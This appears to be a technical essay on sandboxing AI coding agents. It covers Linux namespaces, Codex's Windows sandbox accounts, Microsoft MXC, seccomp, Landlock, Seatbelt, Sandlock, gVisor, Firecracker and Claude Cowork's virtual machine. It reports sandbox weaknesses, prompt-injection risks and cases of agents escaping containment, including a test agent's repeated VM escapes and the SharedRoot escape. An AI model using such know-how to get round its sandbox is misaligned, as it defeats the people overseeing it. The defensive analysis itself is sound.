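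Linux distributions differ on whether to let ordinary users create user namespaces. Bubblewrap, the tool that Claude Code uses on Linux, needs them to build a sandbox without root privileges. But a process that creates one gains capabilities inside it, which give it access to kernel code that previously only root could use, such as the code that configures firewalls. Any local user could then exploit a flaw in that code.

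For this reason, Debian at first allowed only root to create user namespaces. It opened them to everyone in version 11, in 2021, because it had concluded that the benefit to browsers and other sandboxed programs outweighed the risk. Ubuntu has instead become stricter since version 24.04, giving an ordinary program no capabilities in a new user namespace unless an AppArmor profile allows it. Agent developers have to handle both policies. The release notes for version 0.85.0 of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, include an entry, marked as a revert, about falling back to Landlock rules alone on machines without user namespaces.

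One reason to allow unprivileged user namespaces is that the older alternative, a setuid helper that runs as root, is also a target for attackers. A sandbox can also reduce the risk of user namespaces while keeping much of the benefit. Bubblewrap normally drops its capabilities before it runs the confined command, and it has an option that prevents the command from creating further user namespaces. Together, these measures keep untrusted code from using the extra parts of the kernel that user namespaces expose, unless the harness runs that code outside the sandbox.

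### OpenAI's first sandbox for Windows

Windows sets the same kind of limits with different mechanisms. A security identifier, or SID, corresponds to a Linux user or group ID, although Windows also gives one to each login session. Every file has an access control list that specifies what each SID may do with it. Each process has an access token containing its account's SID, its groups and its privileges, and Windows checks this token against the file's list.

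Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI used these parts. Daniel Vaughan's *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026) dates the post to May 13, 2026. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. OpenAI wanted Codex to have the same default on Windows as on other systems, with commands able to read almost any file, write only in the workspace, and use the internet only if the user allows it.

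Wiesen rejected three existing Windows features, including AppContainer and Windows Sandbox. AppContainer provides a real boundary, but Microsoft designed it for applications whose needs are known in advance, and Codex runs shells, build tools and whatever other programs the model chooses. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated the agent from the developer's actual files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.

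Windows integrity levels came closer to working. Windows can label a process as less trusted and stop it from writing to anything with a higher label. OpenAI could have given Codex and its workspace a low label, but then every other low-integrity process on the machine could also have written to the developer's project.

The first working design ran under the developer's own account and needed no administrator. Codex created a synthetic SID called `sandbox-write`, which belonged to no real user. It added this SID to the access lists of the workspace and any other folders the user had made writable, but denied it write access to `.git` and two folders with agent settings.

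Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token, which makes Windows check every write twice. Windows allows the write only if the developer's account has permission and at least one SID on a separate list in the token does too. That list contained `sandbox-write`, the current login session and Everyone (the SID that covers all users). A command that tried to change a file in another project would pass the first check but normally fail the second.

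Under this design, the code can still read the developer's keys, because the second check applies only to writes. It can also write to folders outside the workspace that all users may write to, because Everyone is on the list and these folders pass both checks. OpenAI's product documentation, *Windows*, warns that the sandbox can't fully protect such folders.

The network restriction was even weaker. Creating firewall rules generally requires an administrator, so Codex set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address and made Git's connections fail. It also placed dummy versions of two remote-access programs ahead of the real ones. Many ordinary tools follow these settings, but a program that opens its own connection bypasses them. Wiesen calls the restriction "advisory" and says it wasn't designed to withstand hostile code.

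### The second design, with its own accounts

Windows Firewall can block a user or a program, but it can't match a synthetic SID in a token's restricted list. A rule for the developer's account would have cut off the developer too, and a rule for Python would have applied to every Python process on the machine. OpenAI therefore gave up on avoiding administrator approval, and setup now requires it. During setup, Codex creates two local accounts, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`, and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline`.

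Codex runs as the developer, and Windows would not reliably let it start a process as another user with a restricted token. So Codex starts a small program, the command runner, as the sandbox user. The runner creates the write-restricted token and starts the command with it. Codex encrypts the passwords of the two sandbox accounts and stores them where the sandbox users can't read them.

A new Windows account can't normally read another user's profile folder, which holds documents, keys and program settings. On Linux, this would be the main reason to create the account. But OpenAI wanted Codex to read what the developer can read, so the setup program grants the sandbox users read access to the developer's profile and to the Windows and program folders. The separate accounts are useful mainly because they make the firewall rule possible. Secrets in readable files remain exposed, and if the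 user allows network access, hostile code may be able to send them out.

The second design leaves code with less access after some escapes. If code gets around the write restriction but stays under the same account, it has the access of an ordinary local user, without the network. In the first design, it would have the developer's access. Neither design helps if the harness runs a command outside the sandbox, because the harness runs as the developer.

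Some users still get the first design, which OpenAI keeps as a fallback for machines where setup fails, for example because company policy forbids new local accounts or firewall changes. In other cases, Codex creates the accounts, but Windows policy doesn't let them start commands. A company that manages its laptops strictly may therefore end up with the weaker sandbox unless its IT department makes an exception.

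### Microsoft's execution containers

In June 2026, Microsoft released a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). An agent's developer declares which files and network destinations a piece of code may use, and MXC chooses a container to enforce those limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes the goal as letting agents do useful work "without being granted the full authority of the user's session".

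Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, found from the source code that MXC's default container on Windows builds on AppContainer, which Wiesen had rejected. MXC makes AppContainer more flexible by taking a policy with each command. An AppContainer process has its own SID and starts with almost no access. Windows Firewall can match that SID, so MXC's code can restrict one sandboxed program's network access without creating a user account. OpenAI could not do this with its synthetic SID. But in August, Microsoft still listed blocking outgoing traffic and filtering by host as unsupported on Windows.

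OpenAI added MXC to Codex in September, and users could select it from September 17, according to the commit messages collected in Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI added a setting, off by default, that makes Codex prefer MXC where Windows supports it. If a user explicitly selects MXC and it fails, Codex doesn't silently switch to an older sandbox.

According to the same messages, when Codex manages network access through a proxy, MXC can't stop sandboxed code from connecting to services on the laptop itself, because MXC allows local connections either in both directions or not at all. Sandboxed code could then contact a local database or development server.

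Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, reports that MXC became generally available in October. In June, the project's documentation warned users not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. Anyone who plans to rely on MXC should check whether that warning still applies to their version and container.

### Windows accounts for agents

Microsoft's work on agent identity does not always involve a separate account. In Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the example coding agent runs in the user's session, and Windows can tag its processes and tokens to show that an agent was responsible. The tags help investigators afterwards but don't stop the agent from opening files. According to the October announcement, Windows will "soon" use Entra, Microsoft's identity service, to help distinguish agents from people. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to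 Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports that new tools announced in November let administrators find 60 types of local agent, including Claude Code and Codex, and restrict unapproved ones.

An experimental part of MXC called Isolation Session does create a real account. According to Holmwood, Windows sets up a new user for the agent, shares selected folders with it, runs the code, and then removes the user. The agent has a different SID from the developer, so by default Windows denies it access to the developer's profile, personal registry settings and login token. The agent also can't decrypt secrets Windows has encrypted for the developer. Isolation Session is much closer to a dedicated Linux account than Codex's sandbox users are, because the agent can access only the developer folders that someone chooses to share.

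In the June preview, Holmwood could not tell whether the agent's account would be an ordinary local user or something more restricted, because its exact privileges depended on a Windows component that Microsoft had not yet released.

When the developer shares a folder, Windows gives the agent access to everything inside it, so sharing the root of a drive by mistake would expose nearly the whole machine. MXC therefore drops requests to share drive roots and the main system folders. According to a comment in the code, this filter is an emergency measure and does not recognize several other ways of writing the same paths.

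## Kernel rules that stay attached to a process

An account's permissions apply to every program that runs under it. The kernel can also attach rules to a single process, and any processes started by that process normally inherit them. This lets the developer's editor and the agent's shell share an account while only the editor can open the SSH keys.

Linux has four widely used mechanisms of this kind, and macOS has Seatbelt:

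| Mechanism | Who sets the rules | What a rule refers to | Who can loosen them later | What a child process gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp | Any process, for itself | System calls and their numeric arguments | Nobody | The same filters |
| Landlock | Any process, for itself | Folders, ports, signals and local sockets | Nobody | The same rules |
| AppArmor | An administrator | File paths, capabilities and types of network connection | An administrator | The same profile, a different one or none, as the profile specifies |
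| SELinux | An administrator | Labels on processes and files | An administrator | The same label, unless the policy assigns another |
| Seatbelt | Any process, for itself | File paths, network connections and system services | Nobody | The same profile |

A sandbox tool applies the rules before any hostile code can run, because such code would never restrict itself. The tool starts a child process, which applies the rules to itself before running the agent's command.

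### Seccomp filters

A program uses system calls to the kernel for anything outside its own memory, such as opening a file or starting another program. A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before carrying out each call. The filter receives the call's number, the calling convention and up to six arguments. Depending on the filter's result, the kernel carries out the call, returns an error, kills the process or passes the decision to a supervisor.

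The arguments are numbers, and some of them are memory addresses. When a program opens a file, for example, it passes the address of the file's name, and the filter can't read the name stored there. A filter can therefore block a type of call completely, but it can't allow access to the project folder while refusing access to `~/.ssh`. Docker ran into this limit with Copy Fail because the older system call keeps the socket type in memory.

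The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents a filter's inability to read memory as a protection, because a program could otherwise change the contents after the check. The documentation also warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code that a process can use.

Filters stay in place when a process runs a new program, so a filter on the agent's shell also applies to npm and to any script npm starts. A process can add filters but not remove them, and if two filters give different results, the kernel applies the stricter one.

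The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* strongly recommends listing the permitted system calls instead of the forbidden ones. A list of forbidden calls must be updated whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call, and a program can often get around it by making a forbidden request in another form.

### Landlock

Unlike seccomp, Landlock can distinguish between folders. The kernel applies Landlock's rules after resolving a name to a file, so changing the name in memory doesn't affect the check.

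*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains that a process first lists the kinds of action it wants to restrict, such as reading files or making TCP connections. The kernel then refuses all actions of those kinds except where a rule allows them. Actions that are not on the list stay allowed. A rule for a folder covers everything inside it, and Landlock cannot exclude any of the contents. A tool that allows reading the home directory therefore also allows reading `~/.ssh`. To keep `~/.ssh` unreadable, the tool has to list the permitted subfolders individually.

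A process can add further sets of rules, up to 16 layers. If D is everything that the account and the kernel's other checks allow, and L₁ to Lₙ are what each layer allows, the process can do only what all of them allow:

A = D ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

A new layer can therefore shrink A but never enlarge it.

Landlock's first version, in Linux 5.13, covered only files. Version 4 added TCP ports, version 6 added signals and some local sockets, and version 10 added UDP. Until version 9, Landlock couldn't stop a process from connecting to a service through a socket file, so code confined to the project folder could still contact Docker's engine if its user account had permission.

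Version 12, which the October 2026 documentation covers, adds rules that let a process give up the right to create namespaces and the use of capabilities. This includes capabilities it would gain inside a new user namespace, which `no_new_privs` doesn't block. Salaün recommends restricting both namespaces and capabilities, because restricting only one leaves a way to reach more of the kernel.

Landlock still leaves some gaps. Its network rules refer to ports, so a rule that lets the agent contact its model service on port 443 also lets it contact almost any website. The TCP rules don't cover related protocols such as Multipath TCP, which a sandbox tool has to block separately. Landlock also can't stop a process from changing the mode bits of files its account owns, even files the process can't read. The process can also keep using files that were already open when the rules took effect.

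Landlock separates processes that share an account. A confined process can't inspect a process outside its own set of rules, so it can't read the access tokens in the developer's open terminal. Normally, only a separate account would prevent that.

Salaün advises programs to check which version the kernel supports and apply as many of their rules as they can. This is sensible for a document viewer that needs some protection from its own bugs, but a tool meant to contain hostile code could end up running on an old kernel with the network open, without anyone knowing. Sandlock, described below, refuses to start on a kernel with a version older than 6.

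### AppArmor and SELinux

With AppArmor and SELinux, an administrator writes the rules, and the kernel enforces them regardless of what the program does. If the administrator attaches a profile to the harness's program file, the kernel confines the harness every time it starts. Code that takes over the harness can't remove the profile without administrator rights. The rules can even restrict a process running as root, as long as they don't let it change the policy.

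AppArmor identifies files by path. SELinux gives each file and process a label, and its policy specifies which files a process may use based on those labels. If a file moves to another folder, AppArmor applies the rules for the new path, but the file usually keeps its SELinux label.

AppArmor restrictions are less certain than seccomp or Landlock restrictions to carry over to the programs that a process starts. An AppArmor profile specifies what happens when the confined process starts another program, and it can let that program run without any profile. If the harness's profile lets the shell start unconfined, the profile does not limit the commands the agent runs in that shell.

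AppArmor and SELinux don't confine a developer's tools by default. Ubuntu has AppArmor profiles for some programs, but most run without one. Fedora uses SELinux but puts programs that a logged-in user starts in a domain with very few restrictions. Someone has to write a policy for the agent, and setting it up requires root, so a coding agent can't confine itself this way when a developer installs it.

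These rules can also interfere with other sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex users on Ubuntu 24.04 may have to load an extra AppArmor profile as root before bubblewrap can create user namespaces. If that fails, they can turn off AppArmor's restriction on user namespaces. OpenAI prefers the profile because turning off the restriction affects the whole machine.

### Seatbelt

A Seatbelt profile can contain rules for files, network connections and system services. kerrnel and rsesek (2020), two developers of the Chromium browser, explained the profile language in their design document because Apple doesn't document it. Their sample profile begins with `(deny default)`, which refuses everything, and then allows reading files in the home directory. A hostile script under this profile could read the developer's SSH keys but couldn't send them anywhere.

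New processes inherit their parent's profile. Apple's *SANDBOX(7)* (2010) explains that macOS generally checks the rules when a process acquires a resource, so a file already open for writing stays writable. This was a problem for Chromium's older sandbox, which started only after a warm-up phase. During that phase, Apple's libraries opened resources that the developers couldn't list and that changed with each macOS release. The newer design applies the profile before loading most of the browser's code. kerrnel and rsesek accepted that macOS updates might break the browser more often, in return for a list of permitted resources they could audit.

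The timing of a profile matters for agents too. A profile applied only to the agent's later commands would not have covered the Claude Code hook that ran before the user accepted the trust prompt.

Seatbelt's future is uncertain. Apple's *SANDBOX_INIT(3)* says the function that applies a profile is deprecated and refers developers to App Sandbox, which Apple designed for packaged applications. In the Apple forum thread *Restricting child process sandbox*, an answer on Apple's behalf says the company doesn't support custom sandboxes. Claude Code, Codex and OpenSSH still depend on Seatbelt. In the August mailing-list thread *sandbox-darwin.c*, an OpenSSH developer asked Apple's developers for help with a replacement, and Schwarze (2026) added that the manual viewer mandoc has used the same interface since 2016. Deprecation doesn't necessarily make the interface weak, but a macOS update could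 break these sandboxes.

### How Sandlock divides the work

*Sandlock* describes a Linux sandbox that combines Landlock and seccomp and needs no administrator rights. Its main idea is to separate decisions the kernel can make using fixed rules from decisions that depend on what the program is doing at that moment.

When Sandlock starts a command, it creates a child process and applies the Landlock rules, then the seccomp filter. The child waits until the supervisor, which runs in the parent process, is ready to receive requests, and then the agent's command starts.

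Landlock enforces the fixed rules on which folders the command may read or write, and seccomp blocks certain system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. Other calls go to the supervisor. For example, if the policy allows only certain hosts, the supervisor checks the destination of each connection. Sandlock looks up each permitted hostname once at the start and keeps the addresses, so the command can't be redirected if a hostname's address changes later. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can safely decide on a request, Sandlock refuses it.

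Sandlock denies access to files outside the permitted folders by default, but it allows every system call that isn't on its blocklist. The Linux man-pages advise against this approach. Build tools use many different calls, so a blocklist probably avoids a lot of breakage, but a dangerous call added to a future kernel would be available until someone added it to the blocklist.

The program that starts the sandbox can also tighten the policy during a run. For example, installing packages requires the network, but running the project's tests may not. The program can have the supervisor report each new command, then cut off the network when the tests begin. *Sandlock* warns against relying on a command's name to stop hostile code, because the code could rename the tool it runs.

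### The race between checking and using an argument

The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the manual for the mechanism that forwards calls to a supervisor, warns that it "must not be used to make security policy decisions". The reason is a race condition. If a supervisor checked a connection in the obvious way, this could happen:

1. The sandboxed code asks to connect and passes the memory address where the destination is stored.
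2. The supervisor reads the destination and approves it.
3. Another thread of the same program overwrites the destination.
4. The supervisor tells the kernel to continue, and the kernel reads the new destination.

Sandlock avoids step 4 for network connections. The supervisor copies the destination into its own memory, checks the copy, and makes the connection itself using a duplicate of the program's socket. The kernel never reads the original destination, so changing it has no effect. According to the manual, the mechanism is meant for this kind of use, in which the supervisor acts on the program's behalf.

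Sandlock can't handle a new command this way, because the sandboxed process has to run the command itself. Before reading the command's arguments, the supervisor freezes every thread and process that could change them, and keeps them frozen until the kernel has taken over. If the system's settings don't allow freezing, Sandlock refuses the command. This method is more fragile, because missing one process that shares the memory would bring the race back, so Sandlock records new processes from the moment they are created.

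Sandlock relies on Landlock for rules about file paths and doesn't give path names to the program that sets the policy, so that program can't base a decision on a name that might change a moment later.

### Stages with different permissions

Sandlock can split a task into stages, each with its own sandbox, and connect them with pipes. In the paper's example, the first stage is allowed to read a confidential spreadsheet, and the second converts the text to capital letters. The second stage has no access to the spreadsheet's folder, so hostile code that took over that stage could read only what the first stage sent.

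An agent could have one stage that reads a downloaded web page without network access and another that uses the network but never receives the page. Instructions hidden in the page could influence the first stage but couldn't make it contact anyone. This protection depends on what the stages pass to each other, because Sandlock doesn't check the contents of a pipe. A compromised stage could send misleading text to the next one.

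Someone also has to find a suitable way to divide the task. The paper concedes that a legitimate step often needs private data, untrusted content and network access at the same time, and sandboxing that step does not separate them.

### Sandlock's measurements

The researchers tested Sandlock on a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U computer with 8 GB of memory, running Pop!_OS 24.04 and Linux 6.18. They timed a command that prints a line of text and took the median of 20 runs. The command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock, including about 5 milliseconds of overhead, and about 44 times as long in Docker. At these speeds, an agent that runs 50 short commands in a minute would be delayed by a quarter of a second with Sandlock and by about 13 seconds with a new Docker container for each command.

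They also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 100,000 requests from 50 simultaneous clients, and took the median of five runs:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 |
| Response time that 99% of requests stayed within | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms |

Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. However, Redis ran under Sandlock's fixed rules, so the test didn't measure the delay from having the supervisor check each message. In a separate test that included those checks, a short exchange between two programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20, while Docker took 19. The difference would hardly matter when an agent calls a model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but a test suite that sends many small messages to a local database might run noticeably slower.

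The researchers also tested whether Sandlock enforced its policy in ten cases, including forbidden reads, a connection to an unapproved host and too many new processes. Sandlock passed all ten, which shows that the rules work for ordinary requests, but nobody was actively trying to defeat them.

### What Sandlock leaves out

*Sandlock* does not try to stop attacks that exploit kernel vulnerabilities. This is the most important limitation because the kernel enforces both Landlock and seccomp. Code that took control of the kernel could ignore Sandlock's rules as well as the account's permissions. For mutually hostile users sharing a machine, the paper recommends a small virtual machine instead.

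Sandlock also isn't designed to stop side-channel attacks, such as inferring secrets from timing, or attackers who already have administrator rights. It can limit memory and the number of processes, but according to the paper, Linux's control groups are stronger against code that tries to exhaust the kernel's resources.

The paper assumes that the supervisor and the agent's harness are trustworthy. Sandlock doesn't need administrator privileges, so a developer would normally run both under their own account. Code that took over either one would have the same access as the developer, including to the SSH keys.

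### Confining a command or the whole harness

Many harnesses apply their sandbox only to individual commands. Anthropic's *sandbox environments* explains that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the shell commands Claude runs and everything they start, but not the rest of a session. Hooks run with the user's full access, as do local MCP servers, which give the agent extra tools. Claude Code's file tools follow separate permission rules, and Anthropic notes that blocking a path in the sandbox doesn't stop the built-in file reader from opening it.

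The kernel enforces sandbox rules only on the processes they are attached to. If the harness runs a command without the sandbox, none of those rules apply to it, and the command has the same access as the harness.

The alternative is to apply the rules to the harness before it starts. Everything it launches then inherits them, including hooks and commands that it mistakenly runs outside its own sandbox. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime package confines the whole Claude Code process this way. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends confining the whole code editor and everything it starts, and running them under a separate account where possible. NVIDIA points out that a harness can inspect a command before starting it but can't control what the command does afterwards, while kernel rules apply to the command and every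 program it starts.

On Linux, the two approaches can work together. Let D be what the account allows, H the rules on the harness, and C the extra rules on a command:

| Where the rules are | Command inside the sandbox | Command the harness runs outside it |
|---|---|---|
| On each command only | D ∩ C | D |
| On the harness only | D ∩ H | D ∩ H |
| On both | D ∩ H ∩ C | D ∩ H |

H can't be as strict as C because the harness has to contact its model service, save its settings and perhaps read a login token. A hook running under H could do the same. A dedicated account also reduces D, so even the upper right-hand cell would no longer include the developer's keys.

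Combining the two is harder on a Mac. According to the answer in *Restricting child process sandbox*, an application can't start a child process with a different profile from its own. A developer who confines the whole harness with Seatbelt would therefore have to run its commands under the same profile or have a separate service start them.

Sandlock can wrap each command or confine the harness itself. If the harness confines itself, only the Landlock rules apply, because the supervisor has to run in a separate parent process.

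Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processed input. Code that took over such an agent could bypass its file checks, leaving only the limits outside the agent. One of the four, NemoClaw, runs an existing agent inside a more secure environment, which can limit the damage even if the agent's own checks fail.

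Rules on the harness apply only to its descendants. If the agent asks an existing service to start a program, the program inherits the service's rules instead. This is one reason to restrict local sockets as well as files.

### Allowing or denying by default

A profile can allow everything except a list of forbidden actions, or deny everything except a list of permitted ones. Developers are more likely to notice a missing entry in the second kind. If the list of permitted files omits a compiler's temporary folder, the build fails and the developer adds the folder, whereas if a list of forbidden files omits a new tool's login token, hostile code can read the token and the developer may never find out. Sandlock ran Python, Node.js and two other common tools without changes once the researchers had granted access to the folders those tools needed.

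A profile that denies operations by default can still allow many of them. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes six Seatbelt profiles for its command-line agent. The standard one, `permissive-open`, denies operations by default and blocks writing outside the project folder, but allows reading most files and using the network. This profile would have allowed the jscrambler hook to read the developer's cloud keys and send them out. The `strict-proxied` profile also restricts reading and sends network traffic through a proxy.

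NVIDIA suggests a policy with four levels. A company first blocks access to critical files, and users cannot override the block. The agent may then read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and may perform a short list of specific actions elsewhere, such as reading one SSH key. Everything else requires the user's approval every time, because an attacker could exploit a remembered approval that the user gave for a good reason. But Claude Code users approve almost every prompt, so requiring approval protects little unless the first three levels keep prompts rare.

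In its guide *seatbelt sandboxer*, the security company Trail of Bits suggests developing a strict profile by running the application under it, seeing what fails, and revising the rules. This works well for a program that does the same things every day. An agent may need a different compiler tomorrow, so a profile that passes today's tests will sometimes block legitimate work. The developer can then allow only the folder or port the new task needs, instead of turning off the sandbox.

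## Limiting the host side of containers and virtual machines

Code that breaks out of a container or virtual machine usually lands in the engine that set up the container, the monitor process that runs the virtual machine, or the host's kernel. Accounts, capabilities and kernel rules can restrict the engine and the monitor just as they restrict the agent:

| Boundary | Landing point | What can still limit the code there |
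|---|---|---|
| Container | The engine or its runtime | A rootless engine, under an account with no secrets |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, an ordinary process | An unprivileged account, namespaces and a seccomp filter |
| Virtual machine | The monitor process | A separate account, a nearly empty folder and a seccomp filter |
| Container or virtual machine | The host's kernel | Only limits that something else enforces, such as a remote server |

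### Container engines

When a developer starts a container with Docker, the command contacts an engine already running in the background. The engine prepares the container's files and network, then calls the runtime, a smaller program that creates the namespaces and starts the agent's code. In the standard setup, both the engine and the runtime run as root on the host. The runtime also enters the container whenever someone opens another shell in it. It may then encounter files that hostile code has altered, and some past container escapes came from mistakes at this step.

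With a rootless engine, the same mistake gives the code only the privileges of the account that started the engine. But an ordinary account can't create network interfaces on the host, so the container's traffic passes through an extra program, which slows it down. Limits on memory and processor use work only if the system lets the account manage its own control groups. Docker's rootless mode has also long lacked support for AppArmor profiles, which Docker used to block Copy Fail's sockets. An administrator may therefore have to choose between a less privileged engine and an AppArmor profile that restricts the code inside the container.

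A rootless engine still uses the host's kernel. Shayon points out in *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* that ordinary containers share the kernel's internal data as well as its code, including the network stack, file caches and memory allocators. A flaw in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet therefore affects every container on the host. Stronger isolation moves this complex work into the sandbox and leaves the host only a few simple operations.

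### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor's second kernel, a process called the Sentry, takes over much of this machinery and asks the host's kernel for as little as possible. Code that tried to use Copy Fail inside gVisor would have sent its request for a cryptography socket to the Sentry, not to the flawed part of the host's kernel.

The Sentry has to process whatever hostile code sends it, so it may well have exploitable flaws of its own. As gVisor (2020) describes, its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors, and run it as an unprivileged user, in namespaces and behind a seccomp filter. It can't open host files either. According to the gVisor documentation, a separate process called the Gofer does that:

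1. The agent's code asks for a file in the project.
2. The Sentry receives the request and forwards it to the Gofer.
3. The Gofer opens the file, if it belongs to the folders that the container may use, and gives the Sentry access to it.

Code that took over the Sentry could request the same project files from the Gofer as before, so it would gain little. To access the developer's keys, it would have to exploit another flaw, either in the Gofer or in the small part of the host's kernel that the Sentry uses.

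These measures don't protect other services on the host. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that an attacker who can reach an exploitable service over the network doesn't need more privileges inside the container, and that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture".

### The process that runs a virtual machine

On Linux, the monitor uses KVM, part of the host's kernel, to run the guest's code directly on the processor. The monitor itself handles the simulated devices. To save a file, for example, the guest's kernel puts a request in memory and notifies the monitor, which reads the request and writes to a disk image on the host. A flaw in how the monitor interprets such requests can let the guest's code take over the monitor process, while a flaw in KVM can let it take over the host's kernel.

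Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent running GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped three times from an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. According to tl;dr sec, AppArmor stopped the agent on one other route.

One response is to use a simpler monitor. QEMU, a common choice on Linux, can simulate a wide range of devices, including old ones that few guests need. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, simulates only a few, so hostile code has less to attack. It runs microVMs, which *SideKernel* (2026) describes as stripped-down guests with a minimal Linux kernel.

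Firecracker also comes with a program called the jailer, which restricts the monitor before any guest code runs:

1. The jailer, running as root, creates a folder and copies Firecracker into it. The operator adds the guest's kernel and disk image.
2. It adds device entries for KVM and the network, and gives them to a user ID that the operator has chosen for this virtual machine.
3. It applies limits on resources, joins a separate network namespace if the operator has set one up, and makes the folder the root of the file system, so the process can't name any file outside it.
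4. It switches to the chosen user ID and starts Firecracker.
5. Firecracker applies seccomp filters to itself, which allow only a few dozen system calls, and then starts the guest.

In the laptop comparison, code that broke through the monitor ran under the developer's account and could read everything there. With the jailer, it would run under an account that owns one disk image and a few device entries. If each virtual machine has a different user ID, the code can't read the memory or disk images of other virtual machines.

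The monitor still needs access to KVM to run a virtual machine, so flaws in KVM still matter. After serious flaws in KVM and the Linux kernel, iximiuz Labs switched off nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another). It suspended its online course *Running Firecracker Under the Jailer* because the exercises need that feature.

Firecracker is inconvenient on a developer's laptop. It needs Linux with KVM, and Amazon designed it without shared folders, so the developer has to copy the project in and out. This inconvenience matters if, as *SideKernel* reports anecdotally, most people who use coding agents don't run a sandbox. But other products can borrow the jailer's method. *Jailer (Security Isolation)* describes how BoxLite, an agent sandbox, restricts the helper process that runs its virtual machine. BoxLite filters the helper's system calls and limits its resources. It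 also cleans the helper's environment variables, so code that takes over the helper is less likely to find an access token in them.

### Root inside the guest

Docker Sandboxes gives the agent `sudo` rights inside a virtual machine and relies on the hypervisor, rather than limits on the agent's account, to protect the host. The agent can then install system packages without asking anyone. This is reasonable as long as the developer doesn't depend on any limit enforced by the guest's kernel. However, root can use the guest's device drivers directly, which gives hostile code more ways to send malformed requests to the virtual machine monitor.

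Anthropic's original design for Claude Cowork instead ran the whole agent inside a guest virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user, using Apple's Virtualization framework on macOS and Microsoft's equivalent on Windows. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside analysis of the disk image and logs, found a dedicated user account for each session.

Cowork has six isolation mechanisms. Anthropic deliberately kept the four inside the guest minimal and relied mainly on the two outside it. For example, Pluto Security found that sessions in the guest are separated by user accounts. If the agent became root there, it could read every account's files. Pluto Security also describes network filtering on the host, which root in the guest can't change.

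After the upload to an attacker's account, Anthropic put a proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other API request. But code that became root in the guest could probably bypass the proxy, and a filter on the host that checked only the destination would let the upload through again.

Anthropic wrote that only the selected workspace and a settings folder on the host were visible to the guest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, however, researchers demonstrated an escape called SharedRoot, which used a writable mount that exposed the whole host file system to guest root. Code that became root in the guest could therefore access everything the logged-in Mac user could. The limit to selected folders depended on the guest's kernel keeping an ordinary user from becoming root.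 If the host had shared only the selected folders, the same kernel flaw would have exposed only those folders.

### Moving Cowork's agent loop to the host

Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host so that Claude could still help when the virtual machine failed to start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, when this happens in a local session, Claude's file and web tools continue to work, but shell commands and code written by Claude fail with an error instead of running on the host.

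Those tools now run on the host, along with the code that checks which folders they may use. In the original design, the file tool would have stayed inside the virtual machine even if it had a bug. Now a similar bug could expose any file the user's account can open. Anthropic judged the security impact to be minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent executes. That reasoning seems right for a hostile npm package, but less so for a prompt injection that makes Claude call its file tool with an unexpected path.

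Some extensions have no such check. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, written for the government edition, explains that hooks and local MCP servers run under the user's account, outside the virtual machine. The same desktop application has a Code mode whose commands run directly on the computer. On macOS and Linux, these commands normally run in a process sandbox, but on Windows they run without one. A user who switches from Cowork to Code in the same window may therefore lose the protection of the virtual machine without noticing.

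Isolation also hides the guest from security software. Companies often install software on every laptop to watch for suspicious behavior, but Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software only as a single process. Administrators can collect event logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, so code that escaped a sandbox would reach Anthropic's servers instead of the user's laptop. On individual Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on the device before October 6, 2026 still run locally. Anthropic creates a sandbox for each cloud session and destroys it when the session ends. All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the session's tokens expire within hours.

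A cloud session can still request local files from the desktop application. The application limits these requests to connected folders and checks the user's permissions for each one, so the laptop's security depends on those checks. The files also leave the laptop, because Anthropic processes them on its servers.

### OpenShell and the location of its supervisor

A supervisor can protect credentials only if escaped code doesn't end up where the supervisor runs. The documentation for OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents, describes two arrangements. In the one described in *How OpenShell Works*, a supervisor runs inside each sandbox. It starts first, fetches the policy from a central gateway, and launches the agent as a child process with fewer privileges. Code that became root in that sandbox could take over the supervisor and use any credentials it held.

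NVIDIA's product page, *OpenShell*, instead describes a supervisor that runs outside the agent's workload. Abdollahi and colleagues, who worked with version 0.1.2, also describe this arrangement, so NVIDIA appears to have changed the design. Inside the agent's sandbox, OpenShell now runs only a small unprivileged process, the broker. The broker uses seccomp to intercept the agent's attempts to open connections and sends them to the supervisor, while Landlock limits which files the agent can access. OpenShell blocks every other network path out of the sandbox.

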